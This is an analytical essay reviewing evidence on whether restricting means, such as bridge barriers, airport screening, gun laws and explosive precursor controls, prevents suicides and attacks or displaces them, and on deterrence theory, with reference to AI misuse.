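Toronto's Bloor Street Viaduct once had more suicides a year than any bridge in the world except the Golden Gate. Workers built a barrier there between April 2002 and June 2003. Sinyor and Levitt (2010), in *Effect of a barrier at Bloor Street Viaduct on suicide rates*, compared the nine years before construction with the four years after it. Deaths at the viaduct fell from 9.3 a year to none, but deaths by jumping across the city barely changed, from 56.4 a year to 56.6. Deaths by jumping from other bridges rose from 8.7 a year to 14.2, a statistically significant increase that looked like displacement. In an editorial quoted by the University of Bristol, David Gunnell and Matthew Miller said the study was a reminder that "means restriction may not work everywhere".

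Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues (2017), in *Did the suicide barrier work after all?*, repeated the comparison with 11 years on each side.

| Deaths per year, adjusted for population growth | 1993–2003 | 2004–2014 | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viaduct | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.009 (0.0005 to 0.19) |
| Other bridges | 9.6 | 10.0 | 1.03 (0.76 to 1.40) |
| Buildings | 38.1 | 41.2 | 1.08 (0.94 to 1.24) |
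| All jumping | 57.0 | 51.3 | 0.90 (0.80 to 1.01) |
| All other methods | 190.8 | 160.4 | 0.84 (0.76 to 0.93) |

The increase at other bridges had almost disappeared, and deaths from all bridges together had fallen by nearly half. Total deaths by jumping fell by 5.7 a year, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Sinyor and colleagues reasonably conclude that suicide by jumping declined and that the barrier appears to have had its intended effect, but the figures don't establish this.

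The longer study makes later displacement look smaller by counting 2002 and 2003 as "before", although the barrier was going up in those years and deaths at the nearest comparable bridge were already rising. Including those years raises the baseline for other bridges from 8.7 to 9.6. Also, suicides by other methods fell by 16%, more than the 10% fall in jumping, so something else was apparently reducing suicide in Toronto. If it affected jumping too, the barrier may account for little of the fall of 5.7.

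But the first study could not have settled the matter either, because it had too little statistical power. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose deaths by jumping vary from year to year only by chance, around an average of 56. The difference between a nine-year average and a four-year average then has a standard error of

√(56/9 + 56/4) ≈ 4.5 deaths a year

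To be statistically significant, a change had to be about twice its standard error, or roughly nine deaths a year. The barrier stopped about nine deaths a year at the viaduct. Even if all of those people had lived instead of switching, the study would have had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the fall. Its finding of no change was compatible with anything from about nine fewer deaths a year to nine more.

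With 11 years on each side, the standard error drops to about 3.2. The chance of detecting the full reduction of nine deaths rises to around 80%, but if half of the people blocked had died by jumping elsewhere, the chance would be only about 30%. These estimates are too high, because real deaths vary more than the calculation assumes. Total suicides in the city would have been an even worse measure, because the viaduct accounted for fewer than 4% of them.

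The first study did detect a rise in deaths at other bridges, so low statistical power can't explain it. Sinyor and colleagues suspect that press coverage contributed. They counted 207 articles about suicide at the viaduct between 1998 and 2003, nearly half of which mentioned the barrier's cost. Each article was associated with about 1% more deaths from bridges in the following year and 0.6% fewer from buildings, so coverage may have affected where people jumped more than whether they jumped. The researchers also suggest that sceptical reports about the barrier contributed, but they found no significant link between such reports and later deaths.

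A barrier's effect on an area's jumping suicides is easier to see when one site accounts for a larger share of them. Before it had a barrier, the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne accounted for 41% of jumping suicides in the state of Victoria, while the viaduct accounted for 16% of those in Toronto. There were none at the bridge afterwards, and *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* (2023) found a fall across the whole state. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* describes a bridge in Auckland where the city removed the barriers in 1996. Deaths there rose from 1 a year to 3.2, then stopped when a new barrier went up in 2003. The number of jumping suicides in the city as a whole didn't change, but a difference of three deaths a year would be very hard to detect in that number.

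A study that finds no fall in total deaths is weak evidence of switching unless it could have detected a fall. Harvard School of Public Health's *Means Matter* notes that many barrier studies had too little statistical power to examine whether people turned to other methods.

### What economists assume

Economists who estimate whether a restriction is worth its cost have to choose a figure for switching anyway. Ryen and Vimefall (2025), in *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions*, found 16 such evaluations, four of them about means restriction. One of the four calculated only how many deaths a scheme would have to prevent to pay for itself. The other three made different assumptions:

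- An evaluation of barriers at Australian bridges and cliffs assumed no substitution, because a pooled analysis had found no effect at nearby sites.
- A study of pesticide bans in 14 countries assumed a small amount.
- An evaluation of a barrier on the Golden Gate Bridge assumed that everyone it stopped would attempt suicide by other means.

The Golden Gate evaluation still found the barrier highly cost-effective, at about $180,000 per life saved. It set s to 1 in the formula, so the whole benefit came from people surviving the second attempt. It also assumed that 12% to 13% of those survivors would later die by suicide. A restriction can therefore be cost-effective even under a very pessimistic assumption about switching. The Australian assumption is less safe, because failing to find an effect nearby doesn't show there was none, and people might also have switched to a method other than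 jumping.

### When a new method becomes known

When gassing spread in England and Wales between the wars, total suicides rose. Researchers have also studied a case where it was mostly knowledge that spread. In 1998 the media in Hong Kong widely publicised a suicide by a method that had been almost unknown there. Other people began to use it, and it spread to Taiwan, which shares a written language with Hong Kong, and later to Japan and South Korea, which do not. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2014) studied its spread through East and Southeast Asia and found no evidence that the materials had rapidly become easier to get. They suggest that media reports affected where and when the method caught on.

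In Hong Kong, deaths by the new method rose from 21 in 1998 to 325 in 2003. The shares that Chang and colleagues report imply that total suicides rose from about 950 to 1,270, while suicides by other methods hardly changed. If people had only switched methods, suicides by other methods should have fallen by about 300. Liu, Beautrais and colleagues (2007) also found no matching fall in older methods in Hong Kong or urban Taiwan between 1997 and 2002, and concluded that the new method and its wide coverage may have contributed to the rise in suicide.

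An earlier Hong Kong study suggested the opposite, but it covered only the first few years, which were misleading there as in Toronto. Its data ended in 1999, by which time the method accounted for a tenth of suicides, and it found the overall rate unchanged.

The timing is less neat than these totals suggest. Chang and colleagues fitted straight lines to the yearly rates and looked for years when the slope changed. In Hong Kong, the total rate was already rising before 1998 and did not rise faster when the new method appeared. In Taiwan, *Suicide epidemics* dates the start of the rise to 1992, about seven years before use of the new method rose sharply. Suicides by other methods had been rising quickly there but levelled off around 1997. The new method may have caused extra deaths just as the total would otherwise have stopped rising. Or the total may have been set to keep rising anyway,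 and some people used the new method instead of an old one. *Suicide epidemics* considers the second explanation less likely, because other methods levelled off about two years before use of the new one rose sharply, but it doesn't rule it out.

The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 is another possible cause. Chang and colleagues reply that a recession should not increase suicide by only one method, and that the crisis also hit Japan and South Korea, where the method did not spread until years later. Their first point is not decisive, because people in despair over debt might choose whichever method was in the news. Still, the crisis can't easily explain why the method kept spreading in Taiwan until 2006.

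Among Japanese men, deaths by the new method rose by about 2,600 a year between 2002 and 2005, but deaths by other methods fell by about 1,900, so most of the increase looks like switching. Total suicides rose among Japanese women. In South Korea and Singapore, there was no link between the new method and total suicides, but the method was still new in South Korea and remained rare in Singapore.

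Restricting the materials still seems to have helped after the method had spread. In a trial in New Taipei City (2015), customers had to ask a shop assistant for the product and wait for it. Suicides by the method fell, and suicides by other methods did not rise during the trial. Anyone could still buy the product, so a short delay and brief contact with another person may have been enough to stop some people.

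### A suicide manual

A best-selling American book published in 1991 recommended particular methods of suicide to people with terminal illnesses. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) compared suicides in New York City before and after its publication. Deaths by one recommended method rose substantially, but deaths by other methods and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly.

Marzuk and colleagues (1994) then examined the whole country. Between 1990 and 1991, deaths by one recommended method rose from 334 to 437 (31%), and deaths by another rose from 3,143 to 3,314 (5%). They found no change in suicides by any other method or in the total number of suicides. They say this supports the idea that the book influenced people's choice of method but cannot conclusively prove it. With one year on each side and no comparison country, they could not separate the book's effect from a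 trend already under way, and the 5% rise especially could easily have had another cause.

The book could have caused all 274 deaths in the two increases without visibly raising the total number of suicides. The United States had about 31,000 suicides a year, and chance alone would produce differences of about 274 between one year's total and the next. The lack of a visible rise therefore doesn't show that the book only redirected people who would have died anyway.

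Publicity about a method can add deaths by prompting attempts by people who would not otherwise have made one, or by moving people from a method they would probably have survived to one they probably would not. If it does neither, only the mix of methods changes. Hong Kong's figures suggest that publicity added deaths there in at least one of these ways. The American figures show that the mix changed, but not whether publicity added deaths.

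These cases are closer to AI than a bridge or a gas supply is, because the information spread while the objects stayed about as available as before. They suggest that restricting knowledge can help even when the materials are already on sale. But besides giving instructions, a newspaper story or best-seller shows a large audience that other people have used a method, and may make it seem acceptable. An AI model that answers one user in private has less of that effect, although it can give that user far more help than a book can.

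## Does restricting weapons and materials reduce attacks on other people?

Someone who wants to kill other people may have months to prepare, a choice of several weapons that would work, and accomplices who can look for a way around an obstacle. There is less evidence about these attacks than about suicide, and they are rare enough that chance can easily hide a restriction's effect or create the appearance of one.

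### Airport screening and hijackings

Hijackers seized or tried to seize 8 American airliners between 1961 and 1967, and 124 between 1968 and 1972. From 5 January 1973, the government required airlines to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. There was one hijacking that year and ten more by September 1976.

Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, tried to work out how much of the fall came from the searches. He used data through 1972 to estimate how hijackings responded to the chance of arrest, the chance of prison after arrest and the length of sentences. He then forecast hijackings for 1973 to 1976, assuming that the searches had never begun and the chance of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level of 81%. The forecast was 41 to 60 more hijackings than the 11 that took place.

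Landes attributes about 55% of that difference to the searches themselves and the rest to a higher chance of arrest once a hijacking was under way. Few studies estimate the effects of a restriction and a threat of punishment in the same data, and here both seem to have mattered. The split is rough, though, because the searches probably produced some of the extra arrests. A crew can more easily challenge a hijacker's false claim to be armed if guards have searched the passengers. The United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to prosecute or return hijackers.

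Landes calls the whole effect deterrence, but a checkpoint also restricts means, because guards take away the guns they find. The figures can't separate the two effects. As Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) explain in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, the official count covers only hijackers who got past the security gates. It leaves out both would-be hijackers who stayed home and those whose guns the guards found.

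Before 1973, 15 of the 60 hijackers whom police caught went to mental institutions, compared with 2 of the 12 caught afterwards. Landes infers that mentally ill hijackers responded to the risk of arrest as much as anyone else. Twelve people are too few to show that, and a search would also have stopped an armed man who didn't care about being arrested. Still, mentally ill people, whom one would not expect the threat of prison to deter, did not become a larger share of hijackers.

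Hijacking could also have been a fad that was ending anyway. It declined outside the United States too, from 174 cases in 1968–72 to 56 in the years that followed. The yearly rate there fell by nearly 60%, compared with almost 90% for American aircraft. Landes's lowest forecasts allow for the foreign trend and still imply that the American measures prevented at least 41 hijackings. He found no significant link between those measures and hijackings abroad, so there is no sign that hijackers switched to other countries' aircraft. But foreign airports were also gradually installing detectors, which could have hidden some displacement.

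Dugan and colleagues analysed 826 hijacking attempts worldwide between 1947 and 1985, using a model of how soon each attempt followed the one before. After the measures of early 1973, the rate of new attempts was about 80% lower for flights from American airports and 48% lower for flights from elsewhere, other things being equal. They could not separate the effects of the metal detectors, the agreement with Cuba, and a rule that put police at checkpoints, because all three were introduced within about a month. Hijackings from American airports did not fall after a January 1972 order that let airlines choose among several ways of screening. They also rose again after the 1973 drop, reaching 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983, close to the yearly average before the searches began. Landes's data end too early to show this rise.

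Screening may also have prevented imitation. Dugan and colleagues cite research by Holden, who estimated that each successful American hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, each successful hijacking for ransom led to two, and failed hijackings led to none. If that is right, screening that stops a hijacking from succeeding also prevents some later attempts.

### What terrorist groups did instead

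Until 1972 most American hijackers wanted to reach Cuba, and kidnapping someone would not have got them there. But a terrorist group that wants publicity or the release of prisoners might find a kidnapping just as useful as a hijacking.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for this kind of switching in quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. The interrupted time series used in suicide research follows one series at a time. Enders and Sandler used a vector autoregression, which follows several types of attack at once and lets each depend on the recent history of all of them. With two types of attack and a memory of one quarter, the model is

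H(t) = a₁ + b₁₁·H(t−1) + b₁₂·K(t−1) + c₁·D + error

K(t) = a₂ + b₂₁·H(t−1) + b₂₂·K(t−1) + c₂·D + error

where H is the number of hijackings in a quarter, K is the number of kidnappings, and D is 0 before the detectors and 1 afterwards. If c₁ is negative and c₂ is positive, hijackings fell and kidnappings rose when the detectors arrived, which is what substitution would look like. The b terms carry effects forward in time. If c₁ were −7, b₁₁ were 0.5 and kidnappings had no influence on hijackings, hijackings would fall by 7 in the first quarter and eventually by 7/(1 − 0.5) = 14.

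The detectors reduced hijackings but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents away from aircraft, and 7 more assassinations. On those figures, the detectors were followed by about five more attacks a quarter across the three categories. In terms of the substitution formula, nearly everyone switched to another kind of attack, and Sandler adds that the replacements did society more harm than the attacks they replaced.

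Enders and Sandler give a theory of why groups would do this in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (2001). In their theory, a group has a fixed budget of money, people and time, which it divides among types of attack until an extra dollar spent on any of them would bring the same expected gain. If a government makes one type harder, for example by putting detectors in airports, that type takes more resources. The group still has the same money, people and political aim, so it moves its resources to other types. Cutting the group's resources should reduce every type of attack.

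However, the estimated switching looks too large for this explanation. Sandler reports just over 16 hijackings a quarter worldwide before the detectors. Landes's count of all hijackings, whatever their motive, is about 15 a quarter for 1968 to 1972, so Sandler's 16 must include many by people who were not terrorists. Dugan and colleagues classify only 123 of their 826 cases as terrorist. If the same share applied before 1973, terrorists carried out two or three hijackings a quarter. They could not have replaced those with 19 other attacks unless the resources for one hijacking were enough for seven or eight kidnappings and assassinations. The terrorist share may have been higher in those years, but some of the extra attacks probably had another cause. The model has only 20 quarters of data from before the detectors, and it attributes any lasting rise in kidnappings after 1972 to the detectors,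 even if something else caused it.

The evidence from embassies is more convincing because the target stayed the same. The United States fortified its embassies and missions from October 1976. Sandler reports that attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but that assassinations of diplomats and military personnel outside the protected compounds increased. Attackers seem to have changed both the place and the method.

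Enders goes further than these results when he says in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that "defensive policies do little to thwart terrorism" because terrorists look for the weakest link. He and Sandler found that some types of attack rose and fell together, and that the detectors reduced both hijackings and incidents involving diplomats. Threats of punishment did no better in the same data. Two American laws of 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986 had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

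### Australia's gun law and mass shootings

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's governments responded with the National Firearms Agreement, which banned several types of firearm and tightened licensing. According to the University of Sydney's *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia* (2018), the authorities destroyed more than a million firearms, perhaps a third of those in private hands.

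The public health researcher Simon Chapman has published the best-known studies of what followed. He counts shootings in which at least five people other than the gunman died. Australia had 13 of these in the 18 years up to and including Port Arthur, and then none for 22 years. *NSW elections the three political parties intent on shredding Australia's gun laws* (Chapman, 2019) describes the usual objection, that mass shootings were rare both before and after the law, so the gap doesn't show that the law worked.

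Chapman and colleagues tested this in 2018 and estimated the odds of such a gap arising by chance, if the underlying rate had not changed, at 1 in 200,000. A cruder calculation shows why the odds are so low. If each of 13 shootings was equally likely to fall at any point in 40 years, the chance that all 13 would fall in the first 18 is (18/40)¹³, or about 1 in 32,000. The two methods give different answers, but luck is a poor explanation under either.

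These calculations don't rule out explanations other than the law. Both assume that shootings happen independently and at a steady rate. If one shooting inspires others, they come in clusters, and long gaps are less surprising. Ramchand and Saunders, in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, a review for RAND, note that mass shootings, homicides and suicides were already declining before 1996. New Zealand had several shootings of this size between 1990 and 1997 and then none until 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Its parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons only after that attack. This shows that a country can have a long gap without such a ban, although a gap is less remarkable in New Zealand, which has about a fifth of Australia's population.

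The criminologist Gary Kleck raises a different objection, which Chapman and Alpers (2018) answer in *Australia's 1996 Gun Law Reforms Halted Mass Shootings for 22 Years*. Besides disputing their definition of a mass shooting, he argues that mass shooters don't use the full capacity of semi-automatic weapons, so they could substitute guns that remained legal and do as much harm.

Evidence about ordinary homicides is weaker. Chapman and colleagues reported in 2006 that firearm homicides had been falling at least twice as fast since the law, and that total homicides followed the same pattern, which suggests that killers did not switch weapons. But *Gun Laws and Sudden Death* (Baker and McPhedran, 2007) found a significant effect only on firearm suicides. *Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths* (Lee and Suardi, 2008) tested for sudden breaks in the series and found little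 evidence of any effect on firearm homicides or suicides, and no switching to other methods, though such tests can easily miss a gradual change. Chapman's 2016 study found an accelerating fall in firearm deaths but concluded that it was impossible to say whether the law had caused it. Ramchand and Saunders judge that the strongest evidence is consistent with fewer firearm suicides, mass shootings and killings of women.

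### After Bondi

The run without a mass shooting ended in 2018, when a man killed members of his family at Margaret River in Western Australia. On 14 December 2025, two gunmen inspired by Islamic State attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. The older gunman had a firearms licence and owned his guns legally.

Mass shootings in Australia became less frequent after the 1996 law, but they did not end. By Chapman's definition, the country had two in the 29 and a half years between Port Arthur and the end of 2025, about a tenth of the earlier rate. If all 15 shootings since the late 1970s had been equally likely to happen at any time, the chance of two or fewer happening after Port Arthur would be about 1 in 7,000.

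The Bondi attack weakens the explanation more than the count. Australia bans the most dangerous guns and licenses the people who may own the rest. Many guns remain in circulation. SBS's *Will new gun laws make Australians safer?* reported in June 2026 that there were over 4 million registered private firearms, more than ever before. A licence holder who decides to kill has already passed the main barrier. Kleck's point also looks stronger, because the gunmen killed more people than all but the worst of the earlier shooters, with guns that one of them was allowed to own. But we can't tell from one attack how many others the law had prevented.

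Federal legislators responded in January 2026 with another buyback and tighter licence checks, according to The Jakarta Post's *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026). New South Wales planned to start its buyback in November, according to CNA's *Australian state to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). In the same month, The Queenslander's *'Something has failed'* (2026) described a push in parliament to repeal the new restrictions. It is much too early to measure the effect of these measures, and it may remain so for a long time because there have been only two mass shootings in three decades.

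American researchers have the opposite problem, because mass shootings are more frequent in the United States but gun laws are weaker and vary from state to state. RAND's Gun Policy in America project, the largest review of the evidence, began in 2016 and ended in January 2026 with a set of updated reports (RAND, 2026). In *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (2022), Andrew Morral, who led the project, says that by some definitions mass shootings declined during the federal ban on assault weapons. But he warns that they are so rare, and vary so much from year to year, that researchers would struggle to detect even a fairly strong effect.

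Suppose a state averages two mass shootings a year and a new law halves that. Over five years on each side, we would expect about ten before the law and five after. Even if the law did nothing, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. As with the first study of the Toronto barrier, we would therefore learn little about whether the law worked from a finding of no significant effect.

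### Controls on explosive ingredients

The Bondi gunmen also brought five homemade bombs, but none went off. All the deaths came from weapons that a licensed person could buy ready to use. Governments restricted finished explosives long ago, and many bombers turned to making their own, so legislators have since restricted the ingredients.

The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, is the most developed example. It sorts ingredients into two lists. The public may not buy those on the stricter list above a set concentration, although countries may license some purchases. Businesses with a professional need can still buy them, but sellers must check who the customer is and what the material is for, much as a company that makes DNA to order can check its customers. Ingredients on the other list remain on general sale. For both lists, sellers must report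 suspicious transactions to the authorities, which supports interdiction more than means restriction.

A committee of the US National Academies examined the same approach in *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals* (2018). The committee ranked ingredients by how urgently they needed attention, traced them through the supply chain and compared possible controls by their cost to business and likely benefit to security. It noted that instructions for making bombs are easy to find online. Explosives are therefore a useful case for AI, because these controls are meant to make knowledge that is already available less useful.

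The committee concluded only that restricting ingredients might help to reduce the threat, and it compared the benefits of different controls largely by judgement. Nobody has good evidence on whether controls reduce bombings, because bombings are rare in most countries that have controls, and governments usually introduce the controls alongside more policing and surveillance. People who give up on a bomb because they can't buy the ingredients also rarely tell anyone, so abandoned plots don't appear in any count. After an earlier version of the EU rules took effect in 2014, homemade bombs still killed people in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017.

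Attackers can also use other weapons. In the same years, terrorists in Europe killed many people with vehicles and knives, and in Nice in 2016 one man with a lorry killed 86. Islamic State was urging its followers to use such weapons because they were simple, so they might have done so whatever the rules on ingredients. If some of them did switch from bombs, deaths could have risen or fallen, since most knife attacks kill few people but the Nice attack killed more than most bombs do.

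### Displacement in ordinary crime

Police and city planners have tested far more restrictions against ordinary crime than against terrorism. They fit locks, improve lighting, close alleys and redesign car parks. Critics have long predicted that offenders would just commit their crimes elsewhere. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) tested that prediction in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, using 102 evaluations that contained 574 separate checks for whether crime had moved to another place, time, target, method or type of offence.

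They found displacement in 26% of those checks. In 27%, crime also fell in places or types of offence that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. This can happen when offenders know that security has improved but aren't sure where the improvement ends. A thief who has heard about new locks on one estate may avoid the neighbouring estate too.

These are percentages of checks, not crimes, so they don't mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes happened elsewhere. Only 13 of the evaluations had enough data to compare the crimes displaced to nearby areas with those prevented, and in those, fewer crimes were usually displaced than prevented. Bowers and colleagues (2011) later reviewed policing aimed at small areas and found a similar result. Crime fell in the target areas and tended to fall in the surrounding areas too, though the change in the surrounding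 areas was not statistically significant.

The reviews are good evidence that blocked offenders don't always go elsewhere, but they apply poorly to terrorism. They mostly cover thefts, burglaries and similar crimes, which offenders often commit because an opportunity arises. Researchers usually check the surrounding streets, where displacement is easiest to see, so they would miss a burglar who moved to another town. They also check less often for a change of method than for a change of place, though a change of method matters more for AI misuse.

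### Individuals and groups

The encouraging results come mainly from studies of people acting for themselves. Most of the hijackers Landes studied wanted transport or money, the Australian mass shooters before Bondi mostly acted alone, and the crime reviews concern ordinary offenders. Enders and Sandler provide the strongest evidence that attackers switch methods, but they studied organised groups. A group has members with different skills, can wait for years and often has a political aim that several kinds of attack would serve. The Bondi gunmen shared an ideology with an organisation but were only two people. Explosives controls apply to both individuals and groups.

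Only Dugan and colleagues compare different kinds of attacker facing the same restriction. They report that the measures of early 1973 led to a statistically significant reduction in hijackings by people who were not terrorists, but not in hijackings by terrorists. The estimated rate of attempts fell by 63% for non-terrorists and 47% for terrorists. The terrorist estimate is based on only 123 cases, and the true effect could be anything from a 76% fall to a 17% rise. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and Dugan and colleagues call their support for it weak. The measures may have reduced hijackings by terrorists nearly as much as hijackings by others.

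Their comparison also sorts hijackers by motive, not by whether an organisation supported them. A lone terrorist has the same kind of aim as a group but only his own time, money and skill to find another method. If he switches less than groups do because he lacks their resources, restrictions should work better against him than Enders and Sandler's results suggest. But an AI model that could help him carry out one kind of attack might also help him choose another when the first is blocked, which would bring his ability to switch closer to a group's.

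## How does deterrence work, and whom does it fail to reach?

When Landes estimated how hijackers respond to the risk of arrest and prison, he assumed that they weigh what they would gain from the crime against what they might lose. Economists adopted this view of crime after Becker (1968) argued in *Crime and Punishment* that criminals have much the same basic motivation as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. His model explains why the threat of punishment deters most people and what kind of person it does not deter.

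### Becker's model

In the model, a person commits an offence if he expects to be better off than he would be by spending his time and money on something else. He doesn't know whether a court will convict him, so he averages over the two outcomes. Let p be the probability of conviction, Y what he gains from the offence (in money or satisfaction), f the punishment converted into money, and U the satisfaction he gets from a given amount. His expected satisfaction is

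p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

A potential offender who cares only about the average result and has no better use for his time offends when the gain exceeds the probability of punishment times its severity (Y > p × f).

Suppose a man could steal a machine worth $1,000, and a conviction would cost him the equivalent of $6,000 in lost earnings and liberty. If the courts convict one such thief in ten, the expected punishment is $600, so he steals the machine. If they convict one in five, the expected punishment rises to $1,200, and he does not steal it. Doubling the sentence instead has the same effect, since a one-in-ten chance of losing $12,000 also comes to $1,200.

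For this thief, certainty and severity are interchangeable. A government could then save money on police and courts by catching very few offenders and punishing them very harshly. Becker notes that English-speaking countries tended towards this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But people with experience of the courts generally believed that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the sentence, and early statistical work on seven serious crimes in the United States mostly supported this. In Becker's model, this means that offenders prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. They can prefer risk without enjoying gambling if ten years in prison seems less than twice as bad to them as five.

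### Certainty and severity

Later research has mostly supported the emphasis on certainty. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, found that studies of increased police presence consistently show a deterrent effect, while lengthening sentences that are already long has at most a modest one. In a later chapter with the same title, Nagin refines the principle, arguing that the certainty of apprehension matters most. He also identifies five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing.

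The largest effect was in a randomised trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines, where an imminent threat of jail was a powerful incentive even though the stay would have been short. Longer sentences had much smaller effects. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two convictions for serious crimes faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Helland and Tabarrok compared them with people who had one such conviction and had been tried for a second serious crime but convicted of a lesser one. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among those facing a third strike, though the cost of imprisoning people for so long probably far exceeded the benefit. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect.

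The other two studies concern young people who reach the age at which adult courts take over. Lee and McCrary found almost no sudden drop in offending at 18 in Florida. Hjalmarsson found that young men put their chance of going to jail for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher once they came of age, but found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing. These results are evidence against severity as a deterrent, but not against the certainty of arrest, because coming of age changes what happens after an arrest and leaves the chance of arrest much as it was. Nagin stresses apprehension for this reason.

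Nagin suggests that arrest itself harms a person, because friends and family disapprove and he may lose his job or standing. This would explain why certainty matters without assuming that offenders prefer risk. It also suggests that certainty will deter people less if they have no job or reputation to lose.

More recent reviews agree on the ranking. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, report considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and far less that it responds to the severity of sentences. Tyler (2024) puts the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. In Denmark, for example, the authorities began collecting DNA from people charged with serious crimes. This reduced their later rate of conviction by 42%, according to Washington Monthly's *Where Left and Right Both Go Wrong on Criminal Justice* (2026), an account of work by the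 economist Jennifer Doleac. Their offending may have fallen by even more, because a DNA record should make it easier to convict people of the crimes they do commit.

In focused deterrence, police warn the people most likely to be involved in violence that further violence will bring a swift response, and they usually offer help as well. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* pools 50 controlled evaluations and finds 23% less crime where police tried this. Only nine of the 50 were randomised, so the true effect may be smaller. Police can only warn people they know about, so the warning will not reach a lone actor who has never come to their attention.

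Most of this evidence concerns ordinary crime. There is almost no useful evidence about the gravest crimes and the heaviest penalty, since Nagin's 2013 review concludes that studies of capital punishment provide no useful information about deterrence. Part of the effect of policing is also probably deterrence by denial, because a robber who sees a police officer nearby expects to fail as well as to go to prison. These studies can't easily separate the two effects.

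Daniel Mears and Mark Stafford argue in *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) that most research overlooks how certainty, severity and speed interact. Becker's rule includes part of that interaction because it multiplies the probability of punishment (p) by its severity (f). If either is zero, raising the other has no effect. An attacker who expects to die before the police arrive expects no punishment, so a greater certainty of being found would not deter him, despite the finding that certainty matters more than severity.

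### When the offender can't lose enough

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, reached a similar limit by studying accidents. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) starts with a firm that spends x on precautions and causes harm h with probability p(x). The social goal is to minimize the total of precautions and expected harm, x + p(x)·h. If a court makes the firm pay h whenever an accident happens, the firm bears that same total and will choose the right precautions, even if the court doesn't know what they are.

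Liability can fail to deter a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose $10,000 of precautions would reduce the chance of a $10 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. A firm that would have to pay in full saves $50,000 in expected damages, so it takes the precautions. A firm with only $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it would save only $5,000 and skips them. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and Shavell points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that individuals are often in the same position.

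Deterrence also fails if the firm is likely to escape liability. If victims hold an injurer liable only one time in five, he expects to pay a fifth of the harm. Courts could compensate by charging him five times the harm when victims succeed. In general, if the probability of liability is q, damages of h/q restore the right incentive. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish a cap on what the injurer pays, which comes from limited assets, from a proportional reduction, which comes from the chance of escape. A larger penalty can offset the reduction, but only up to the cap. In the example, the firm would need $50 million for the fivefold penalty to work. An injurer who is both poor and hard to catch is therefore much harder to deter than one who is just one of these.

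The thief in the earlier example also has a limit on how much he can lose. If everything he could lose, including his liberty, is worth $8,000 to him, a sentence meant to cost him $12,000 costs him only $8,000. At a one-in-ten chance of conviction, the expected punishment is $800, and he steals the machine after all. Prison raises the limit by taking away something other than money, and Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies for people who can't pay. But a person can serve at most one lifetime in prison, so someone who already faces the maximum sentence for killing ten people faces no further punishment for killing a thousand.

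Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability, which makes people pay for harm they have caused, with safety regulation. Regulation looks better when people couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, because a safety rule applies before anyone is hurt and doesn't depend on what the injurer owns. Administrative costs and knowledge of the risk often favour liability, since courts act only when harm occurs and a regulator may know less about an activity than the people who do it. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that neither approach is always better and that using both is generally an advantage.

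A mass attack meets both conditions that favour regulation whenever the attacker is hard to catch. However, the injurers Shavell describes don't want an accident, and would obey a rule if they expected an inspection. A man planning murder will not obey a safety rule, so prior regulation can stop him only by binding somebody else who controls what he needs, such as a chemical supplier or an AI company.

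### Attackers whom punishment doesn't reach

Punishment can fail to move an attacker for several reasons, and each corresponds to a different part of Becker's rule.

If he expects to die, as suicide terrorists do, f is close to zero. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva 2005) cites Robert Pape's count of 41 suicide attacks in the 1980s, 100 in the 1990s and 174 between 2000 and 2003. Many mass shooters with no connection to a terrorist group also intend to die. Jillian Peterson and James Densley's database of American mass shooters, the Violence Project, covers public shootings since 1966 in which the attacker killed at least four other people with a gun, excluding those that arose from another crime, such as a robbery. Of the 172 shooters up to 2019, about 30% had been suicidal before the attack, and another 39% had no known history of suicidal feelings but intended to die in the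 attack. Among the shooters who were school students, the two groups together made up 92%.

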